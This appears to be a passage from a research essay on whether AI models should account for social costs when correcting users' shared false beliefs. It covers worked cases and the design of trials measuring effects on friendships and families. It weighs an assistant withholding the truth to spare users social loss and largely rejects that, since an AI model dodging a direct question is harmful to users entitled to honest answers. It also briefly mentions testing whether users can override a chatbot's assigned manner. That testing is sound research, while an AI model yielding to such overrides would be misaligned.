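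Even an assistant that was good at spotting dangerous groups would often be wrong when it suspected one, because such groups are probably rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 in every 1,000 users who mention a shared belief belong to a group that would reject them for dropping it. If the assistant identified 16 of those 20 but also wrongly suspected the groups of 98 of the other 980 users, it would be right about 16 of the 114 groups it suspected, or 14%.

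If the assistant acts on its suspicion by withholding the truth, it needlessly denies 98 people an answer to protect 16. If it answers everyone and offers to talk about how friends might react, the 98 only have to read an extra sentence. Poor information is therefore a much more serious objection to the strong version than to the weak one.

A warning can still do harm. If an assistant tells a woman that her friends may reject her, she might start avoiding them, and the friendships could fade because of the prediction. It is safer for the assistant to ask, "Would this be hard to talk about with people close to you?" Asking this avoids accusing anyone, and she can answer yes without naming anyone.

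To make better guesses, the assistant would need details about people who aren't in the conversation. It might store, without her consent, that a user's sister distrusts vaccines and looks after the user's children. If the sister later saw the record on a shared tablet, it could start the quarrel the assistant was trying to prevent. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI explains in its latest Spec how memories and past conversations should inform a model's understanding of what people want. For social costs, though, what the user chooses to mention in the current conversation is usually enough, because the assistant only needs to know whether help would be welcome.

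### Support for people who leave

Exit programmes help people leave violent extremist groups. Norway started one in 1997, Sweden in 1998 and Germany in 2000, mainly for neo-Nazis. Staff, some of them former members, may help clients find housing, work and therapy, stay safe from their old group and build a new social life.

The reported success rates are high, but they don't show how much the programmes helped. A 2001 evaluation by Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention found that 125 of the 133 people who had contacted the Swedish programme had left the movement. EXIT-Deutschland, the German programme, reports that about 3% of its clients return to extremism. But these clients had mostly decided to leave before they asked for help, so many might have left anyway, and the figures come without a comparison group of similar people who got no help. The figures also don't measure whether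 clients made new friends, which is the result that matters most here.

The order in which the programmes work may be more instructive. Researchers on extremism distinguish disengagement (leaving the group) from deradicalisation (giving up its ideas). Exit staff often deal with practical and social needs first, and the client's beliefs may change later. A debunking dialogue starts with the belief and doesn't provide a mentor, new friends or anyone to call afterwards.

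An assistant can't supply most of what an exit programme offers, and almost none of its users need it. It could still help someone plan a difficult conversation, think about who else could look after the children, or find a community of former believers like those that helped some of the people Engel and colleagues interviewed. The assistant can do this without softening its answer to the original question, and this help also gives the user someone else to rely on.

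### Three cases

In each of these cases, correcting the belief could affect the user's relationships with people who hold it. The social costs column describes the weak version.

| Case | Evidence only | Social costs | Coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mother in an anti-vaccine community asks whether the MMR vaccine causes autism | Answer no and explain the evidence | Answer no, then offer help with her friends' reactions | Answer no, then ask what had worried her |
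| A man mentions a harmless family legend while writing a toast | Write the toast, and correct the legend if he asks about it | Write the toast and leave the legend alone unless he asks | Write the toast, and discuss the legend only if he is curious |
| A 15-year-old doubts his mother's faith | Set out the main arguments and say what is uncertain | Do the same, and ask whether he feels safe discussing it at home | Help him examine his reasons for doubt and for belief |

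**The mother** relies on friends who refuse vaccines to look after her one-year-old while she works. She has asked directly whether the vaccine is linked to autism. Large studies have found no link, and an assistant following any of the three approaches in the table would tell her so.

The strong version of the social-cost view could allow an assistant to dodge a mother's question about her own child's health, which seems a good reason to reject it. Suppose that an unvaccinated child has a 1 in 100 chance of catching measles, that 2 in 1,000 infected children die, and that a death counts as 1,000 points of harm, as it did for Tom. The expected harm from measles deaths is then 0.02 points. If the mother's expected exit cost is 30 points, as Tom's was, the strong version implies that she should keep the false belief. Adding other diseases, serious complications and the children hers might infect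 would raise the expected harm, but perhaps not above 30 points where outbreaks are rare.

The approaches differ mostly in what they add after the answer, and a single reply could combine them. The assistant could say no, describe the best evidence in a few sentences, and ask whether she wants to go through a particular worry or talk about her friends.

A man writing a toast for his grandfather's 90th birthday mentions a story that officials at Ellis Island changed the family's surname. Historians generally reject such stories, because inspectors there worked from passenger lists that shipping companies had prepared. Nothing important depends on whether the story is true, and he hasn't asked. The argument from respect gives the assistant little reason to interrupt, and asking him to rate his confidence from 0 to 100, as a coach might, would be tiresome.

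The assistant is also helping to repeat the story to a room full of relatives, which complicates the case slightly. It can write that the family has always told the story this way, which is true and suits a toast. If he asks it to check the facts, or says he is writing a family history for publication, it should tell him about the passenger lists. A defender of the evidence-only view who worries about small omissions might want a brief note even with the toast. The disagreement makes little practical difference, since he can ignore the note and his grandfather need never see it.

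The teenager asks whether his mother is wrong to believe in God. The evidence-only view doesn't call for a correction, because evidence has not settled whether God exists, and declaring her wrong would overstate what anyone knows. If he asks instead whether the Earth is 6,000 years old, as his church teaches, an honest assistant would say it is about 4.5 billion years old. The assistant can add that many religious people accept this, so he needn't judge his mother's whole faith by the age of the Earth.

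Coaching suits the 15-year-old best, provided the assistant questions his doubts as well as his mother's beliefs. Questioning only her beliefs would steer him out of the religion, and questioning only his doubts would steer him back in. Some parents would object to any such conversation, since they have a legitimate interest in passing on their faith. Their interest is a reason not to campaign against the religion, but the assistant need not refuse to talk, since a boy of 15 can ask a librarian the same questions.

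His possible losses are unusually serious because he depends on his mother for a home and can't easily find another. OpenAI's commitments for users under 18 include encouraging offline relationships and the use of trusted resources. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence. A boy who feels he can't discuss his doubts at home might confide only in the assistant, so it should help him think of someone else to talk to, such as an aunt or a teacher.

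If a teenager tells an assistant about his religious doubts, it shouldn't press him to tell his mother or to hide them from her. The assistant has heard only his account, and she may be more relaxed than he expects, or have had doubts of her own. But if he says he is afraid she would throw him out, his safety matters more than the theology, and the assistant should help him reach an adult he trusts before he says anything at home.

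## How the social effects could be measured

Nobody has measured how often a change of mind during an AI conversation causes friction with friends, so an assistant that warns a user about it is guessing. The methods for measuring this exist, but mostly in separate fields. Debunking researchers know how to change beliefs in an experiment, relationship researchers know how to survey couples, and several recent trials have followed AI users for weeks.

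### The difference to estimate

The effect to estimate is the difference in a user's ties and group belonging, some months later, between having a conversation that argues against a shared belief and having one about an unrelated subject:

**Effect** = average outcome after the debunking dialogue − average outcome after the unrelated conversation

Each person has only one of the two conversations, so researchers can't compare the two outcomes for the same person. But if they assign people to the conversations at random, the two groups start out alike on average, and any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from which conversation people had.

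Comparing users with their earlier selves would be much less reliable, because friendships change for many reasons. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days. By the end, they were on average less lonely but also socialised less. Since every participant used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change.

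A control conversation also helps researchers account for exaggerated reports of influence. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had only chatted about their hobbies.

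The comparison has to include everyone assigned to the debunking dialogue, even people who kept their belief. Comparing only those who dropped the theory with those who didn't could mislead, because someone who drops a theory easily may already have been drifting away from the friends who believe it.

Researchers can roughly estimate the effect on people who changed sides. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the dialogue moved an extra 21.6% of believers across the midpoint of the scale. Dividing the average social effect by 0.216 gives the effect on those people, provided that the dialogue affected nobody else's ties, which is doubtful. A woman whose confidence falls from 95 to 60 has not changed sides, but she might still stop arguing with her sister about the theory. The estimate would then include her improved relationship in the effect on people who did change sides, making that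 effect look too large.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The average change across a person's relationships can be close to zero even when a conversation has changed most of them. Suppose a hypothetical man has ten close relationships, four of them with people who believe the same theory he does. The table shows how satisfied he would be with each relationship after six months, on a scale from 1 to 7, depending on which conversation he had.

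| Person | Believes the theory? | After the unrelated conversation | After the debunking dialogue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best friend | Yes | 6.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Brother | Yes | 5.5 | 5.0 | −0.5 |
| Neighbour | Yes | 5.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Online friend | Yes | 5.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Wife | No | 5.0 | 5.8 | +0.8 |
| Daughter | No | 4.5 | 5.5 | +1.0 |
| Mother | No | 5.5 | 6.0 | +0.5 |
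| Sister | No | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Colleague | No | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| School friend | No | 5.0 | 5.3 | +0.3 |
| **Average** | | **5.15** | **5.14** | **−0.01** |

His ties to believers got worse by an average of 0.9 points, and his ties to non-believers improved by an average of 0.6. A researcher who looked only at the overall average in the last row would conclude that nothing had happened. The average also doesn't show that his closest friendship suffered the most, because it counts his best friend and his neighbour equally.

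Researchers should ask participants which people in their lives share the belief, and report relationships with those people separately from relationships with everyone else. They need to ask before the conversation, because someone who has just given up a theory may start to see his friends' views differently. They can also compare how much relationship ratings vary after the dialogue and after the unrelated chat. If the dialogue improves some relationships and damages others, ratings should usually be more spread out after it, even if the two groups' averages match.

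### What each instrument misses

Researchers already have several ways to measure relationships and belonging, and each leaves out something important.

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship Assessment Scale | Satisfaction with one relationship, from seven questions | The other person's view, and relationships that have ended |
| Inclusion of Other in the Self | Closeness, by choosing one of seven pairs of overlapping circles | Whether the closeness is happy or tense |
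| Group identification scales | How strongly a person feels part of a group | Whether the group still accepts them |
| Loneliness scales | How isolated a person feels overall | Which ties changed |
| List of close contacts | Who is in a person's life, and who has dropped out | People they forget to name, and the reason someone dropped out |
| Reports from partners or friends | How the other person sees the relationship | People who refuse to take part |
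| Contact records | Calls, messages or visits | Warmth, since a quarrel can produce many messages |

Measuring the social effects would take more than one instrument. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social lives but spent as much time with other people, so contact records alone would have missed the difference. A loneliness scale alone could miss lost friendships, because someone who replaces four old friends with four new ones may be no lonelier than before.

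Satisfaction scales can miss the worst outcomes, because someone who no longer speaks to a friend may skip the questions about that friendship. If researchers treat the skipped answers as missing data, they leave out the losses they set out to find. They could give ended relationships the lowest score, but counting them separately seems better because people sometimes lose touch without any ill feeling.

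Partners can describe damage that a believer doesn't notice or won't admit. Lea Kamitz and colleagues interviewed 17 current or former partners of conspiracy believers. The partners described conflict, a breakdown in communication and being harmed themselves. Interviews like these show what a survey should ask about, but they don't show how common the problems are.

Researchers can detect whether people are turning to AI instead of each other by asking the same question about both. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Before and after, they rated how comfortable they would be asking an AI chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. By the end, they were most comfortable asking the chatbot. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups, but not in the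 third, whose chatbot used answers from an earlier survey to tailor its replies. All three groups talked with an AI, so it is unclear how people who hadn't would have answered.

### A study of pairs

The most informative study would follow two people who know each other, only one of whom talks with the AI. In comments to PsyPost, Toribio-Flórez recommended a similar approach called experience sampling, in which both members of a pair answer brief questions during their daily lives. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the CONspiRE project will combine experiments, long-term studies and studies of couples to examine how conspiracy beliefs affect romantic relationships. It will also compare what people say about their partners with implicit measures, which usually rely on fast reactions and may pick up feelings that people hide.

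A study of debunking could work like this:

1. **Find believers.** Researchers survey a large number of people about many subjects and pick out those who believe a conspiracy theory. They invite each one to take part with somebody they talk to at least weekly, such as a spouse, sibling or friend.
2. **Get consent.** Each person decides separately and in private.
3. **Survey both.** Both rate the relationship and their belief in a list of theories, so that the second person can't tell which one matters. The believer also lists up to ten close contacts, says which of them share the theory and answers questions about loneliness and any group they belong to.
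4. **Randomise the believer.** Half have a debunking dialogue. The rest talk with the same AI about an unrelated subject, as in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Researchers do this separately for pairs who share the theory and pairs who don't, so that both kinds are evenly divided.
5. **Follow the first two weeks closely.** Both people answer a few questions on their phones each day, including whether they argued and about what.
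6. **Survey both again after one, three and six months.** The believer says whether they have told anyone about a change of mind. The second person guesses what the believer now thinks, which shows whether they noticed.
7. **Compare the groups as assigned.** Researchers publish their plan in advance, and report pairs who shared the theory separately from pairs who didn't.

Every survey should ask about the second person's own belief, because it might change too. Petrova (2025), in *Long term study shows romantic partners mutually shape political party support*, reports that when one partner's support for a party shifted, the other's tended to shift the same way the following year. If a wife stops believing a theory and her husband does the same four months later, a survey three months after her change would find that they disagree, but one at six months might not. Their marriage could be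 fine by then, although both might have lost the friends who still believe the theory.

Pairs also let researchers check one person's account against the other's. A man might report that he gets on better with his sister now that he has given up the theory, while she reports that he lectures her about evidence.

### Consent when two people are affected

The Kent researchers had ruled out persuading one partner to believe a conspiracy theory. AI dialogues remove much of the practical difficulty of changing one partner's beliefs in an experiment, because an AI can hold thousands of tailored conversations under the same instructions. The AI can also debunk a conspiracy theory instead of promoting one, so researchers don't have to persuade anyone of a falsehood.

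The conversation could still harm the relationship, and part of that harm would fall on the second person, who didn't take part in it. A husband might be glad that his wife has dropped a theory, but if they shared it, he could lose someone who believed it with him. The second person should therefore have a say before the study begins.

Asking the husband to take part can also cause harm, because an invitation that said "your wife believes the Moon landings were faked" would reveal something she may have kept from him. Researchers could instead tell both people that one of them will talk with an AI about a subject that may matter to them, and that the conversation could change that person's views, which could affect how the two get along. Every pair would get the same warning, so the comparison would still be fair. But the results would apply only to people who had been warned, and they may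 handle a disagreement better than people who hadn't.

The end of the study needs similar care. Akbulut and colleagues told participants which version of the chatbot they had used and let them ask for their data to be deleted. In a study of pairs, telling a husband which conversation his wife had would reveal her belief. Telling each person only about their own part would be safer. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand what to do with the husband's answers if his wife asks them to delete her data, because his answers also describe her marriage.

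Contact lists also raise a consent problem, because the people on them haven't agreed to take part. Around 2000, the father of an adult twin complained about a Virginia Commonwealth University questionnaire that asked his daughter about her relatives' health. US regulators criticised the university for not considering whether those relatives were research subjects too. A list of ten friends and what each one believes is similarly sensitive. Researchers can reduce the risk by asking for nicknames and not collecting phone numbers or addresses. They could also ask participants to report only how often they called each person, identified by nickname, without sharing the call log itself.

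Some people should not take part in the trial. If a woman says that her husband might become violent or throw her out if she changed her mind, no result would justify the risk. Nor should researchers leave someone in the control group for six months while they refuse cancer treatment because of a false belief. Excluding these people means the trial would miss the users with the most to lose. To learn about them, researchers would have to study people who changed their minds outside any experiment.

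Researchers should also watch for harm during the study. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) describes a month-long trial in which participants could press a "Report Harm" button during any conversation, although they used it only for technical problems. A button in the chat window would be little use here because harm to the relationship would start later, at home, so the pairs would need someone to contact at any time during the six months.

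### People who stop answering

Six months is longer than most AI trials last, and many participants could drop out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) is the nearest comparison for a study of established users. It surveyed users of the chatbot service Character.AI twice, about a year apart.

| Study | What participants did | Length | Share who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Daily conversations | 5 days | 90% |
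| Luettgau and colleagues | One conversation | 2–3 weeks | About 95% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 12 conversations | 3 weeks | 84% |
| Kirk and colleagues | One conversation | About a month | 87% |
| Kirk and colleagues | A conversation every weekday | 4 weeks | 91% |
| Phang and colleagues | Daily use of ChatGPT | 28 days | 39% |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Two surveys | About a year | 37% |

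The studies count dropouts differently. For instance, Phang and colleagues counted from everyone they recruited, while Akbulut and colleagues counted from those who completed the first session. Still, the table suggests that a study with one conversation and a few paid surveys can keep most participants for a month, though nobody has shown that it could keep them for six months.

Pairs are harder to keep in a study than individuals because both people have to answer. If each person has an 85% chance of staying and they decide independently, about 72% of pairs will remain complete. In the couples study by Miculka and Imhoff, one sample fell from 249 couples to 76, and the other fell from 312 to 263.

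Dropouts would bias the results more here than in a study of belief alone, because a friend who has fallen out with the believer has a good reason to stop answering surveys about them. *Living with AI Companions* uses a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to return and adjusts the results for it. The correction works best when some factor affects whether people return but not their relationships, such as a randomly assigned payment for the last survey. A simpler precaution is to ask both people whether they are still in touch, so that one answer is enough to show that a friendship has ended.

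### How many pairs the study needs

The standard formula for comparing the averages of two equal groups is:

**Number per group** = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.2 in satisfaction with social life. To detect a difference of that size, a study needs 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.04 = 392 pairs in each group.

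That would be manageable, but it assumes the dialogue affects everyone. If it affects only the relationships of the extra 21.6% who cross the midpoint, the average effect falls to 0.2 × 0.216 = 0.043. Because the formula squares d, the researchers would need about 21 times as many pairs, or roughly 8,400 in each group. If only 72% of pairs stayed to the end, they would have to recruit more than 23,000 pairs in total.

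A trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how easily such a small effect could go unnoticed. They measured loneliness and social connection in about 2,000 people before and after four weeks of AI conversations. They estimated that a chatbot designed to build a relationship with the user improved social health by 0.04 standard deviations, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.10. The estimate is almost exactly the size expected here, but it is indistinguishable from zero. The trial would have needed about four times as many participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

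Several changes could reduce the number of pairs:

| Change | Pairs needed in each group |
|---|---|
| None | 8,400 |
| Adjust for how each person rated the relationship at the start | 4,300 |
| Adjust for the starting rating and average three later surveys | 2,600 |
| Double the share of people who cross the midpoint | 2,100 |
| Recruit people whose relationships would change by 0.5 instead of 0.2 | 1,300 |

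The second and third rows are based on an assumed correlation of 0.7 between any two ratings of the same relationship. Adjusting for the starting rating multiplies the required sample size by 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, because long-standing differences between happy and unhappy relationships no longer count as noise. Kirk, Ibrahim and Akbulut all did this for some of their outcomes, and there is little reason not to. Averaging three surveys reduces the sample size further but slightly changes the question, since the result describes the relationship over the whole six months instead of at the end.

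The last two changes are harder to make. Researchers could double the share of people who cross the midpoint by choosing believers just above it, but those people may have few friendships that depend on the theory. Active members of a conspiracy community have more to lose, so an effect of 0.5 is more plausible for them, but they would probably be harder to persuade. If the dialogue moved only 10.8% of them across the midpoint, half the usual share, the study would need about 5,400 pairs per group before any adjustment, or about 1,700 with the adjustment and three surveys.

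Separating pairs who share the theory from pairs who don't also makes it possible to detect effects that cancel out. If the effects on the two kinds are equal and opposite, they average to zero in a study with equal numbers of each, however many pairs it includes. The study can still test whether the effects differ. For effects of 0.043 in each direction, that test needs about 16,800 pairs in total, the same as before, or fewer with the adjustments.

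Even a few thousand pairs would be expensive. A more realistic plan is to survey several thousand believers about their contacts and recruit a friend or partner for only a few hundred of them. The full survey could show whether ties change on average, and the pairs could show whether friends and partners agree with the believers' reports.

### What developers could learn from chat logs

AI developers have far more participants than any university and already have records of what users say. Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and MIT, used an AI model to run about 36 million checks on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for signs of emotional use, such as loneliness or affection. No person read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the resulting labels. They linked the labels to accounts, which let them follow about 6,000 heavy users for up to three months.

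A developer could use the same method to find conversations in which users give up a shared belief, then check whether those users later mention quarrels or lost friends. Logs would be particularly useful for finding rare cases. Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations, and serious social losses may also be concentrated among a few people.

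Conversation logs record only what people choose to type. A man whose friends have dropped him might never mention it, or he might talk to the assistant more because he has nobody else. Someone who loses interest in the assistant disappears from the logs. The logs also have no control group, so a developer couldn't tell whether users who changed their minds would have quarrelled with their friends anyway.

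Surveys can fill some of the gaps, but the sample can shrink sharply when researchers also need to analyse respondents' conversations. Phang and colleagues received 4,076 responses, of which only around 400 came from users whose conversations they could also analyse in detail.

A developer could best use its scale to run a randomised trial of volunteers. Phang and colleagues think users should be told about experiments on emotional well-being and choose whether to join them, and the same should apply to experiments on friendships. If one user in 100 accepted an invitation and 37% of those who accepted were still answering at the end, the developer would have to invite about 4.5 million people to finish with 16,800. Most researchers could not do that, but 4.5 million was only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in early 2025. The volunteers might be unusually trusting of AI companies, which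 would be a serious weakness in a study of conspiracy believers.

Using a classifier to search conversations for social effects intrudes considerably on privacy, even if no person reads the messages. To learn whether a user has lost friends, the classifier has to process what the user says about them, including their religion, politics or health. European data protection law gives all three special protection, and the friends may never have used the assistant. A label such as "left an anti-vaccine group" could also hurt the user if it leaked or a court demanded it. A developer could delete the labels after a few weeks and publish only totals, but following someone for six months requires keeping some record linked to that person throughout. Surveying volunteers seems better than searching everyone's conversations, since researchers can ask only the question that matters and volunteers can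 decline to answer it.

### What simulated users can test

A developer can also have one AI model play the user and another play the assistant. This is a good way to test the assistant's behavior without compromising anyone's privacy. Researchers could create 1,000 invented users who ask the same question about vaccines, and vary only whether their friends share the user's belief. They could then check whether the assistant is vaguer when the friends share it, and whether it offers help with the friends' reactions or urges the user to end the friendships.

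Before their trials, Kirk and colleagues used simulated requests, such as "talk to me like we're close friends", to test whether users could override a chatbot's assigned manner. Their method of controlling the chatbot held up much better than ordinary instructions. They then recruited human participants to study how the chatbot affected people.

A simulation could include a sister who finds out that the user no longer believes the family's theory. The model playing her would produce a believable reply, but that reply would come from patterns in the model's training text and the researchers' instructions. If she forgave the user in 900 of 1,000 runs, that would not mean that 90% of real sisters would.
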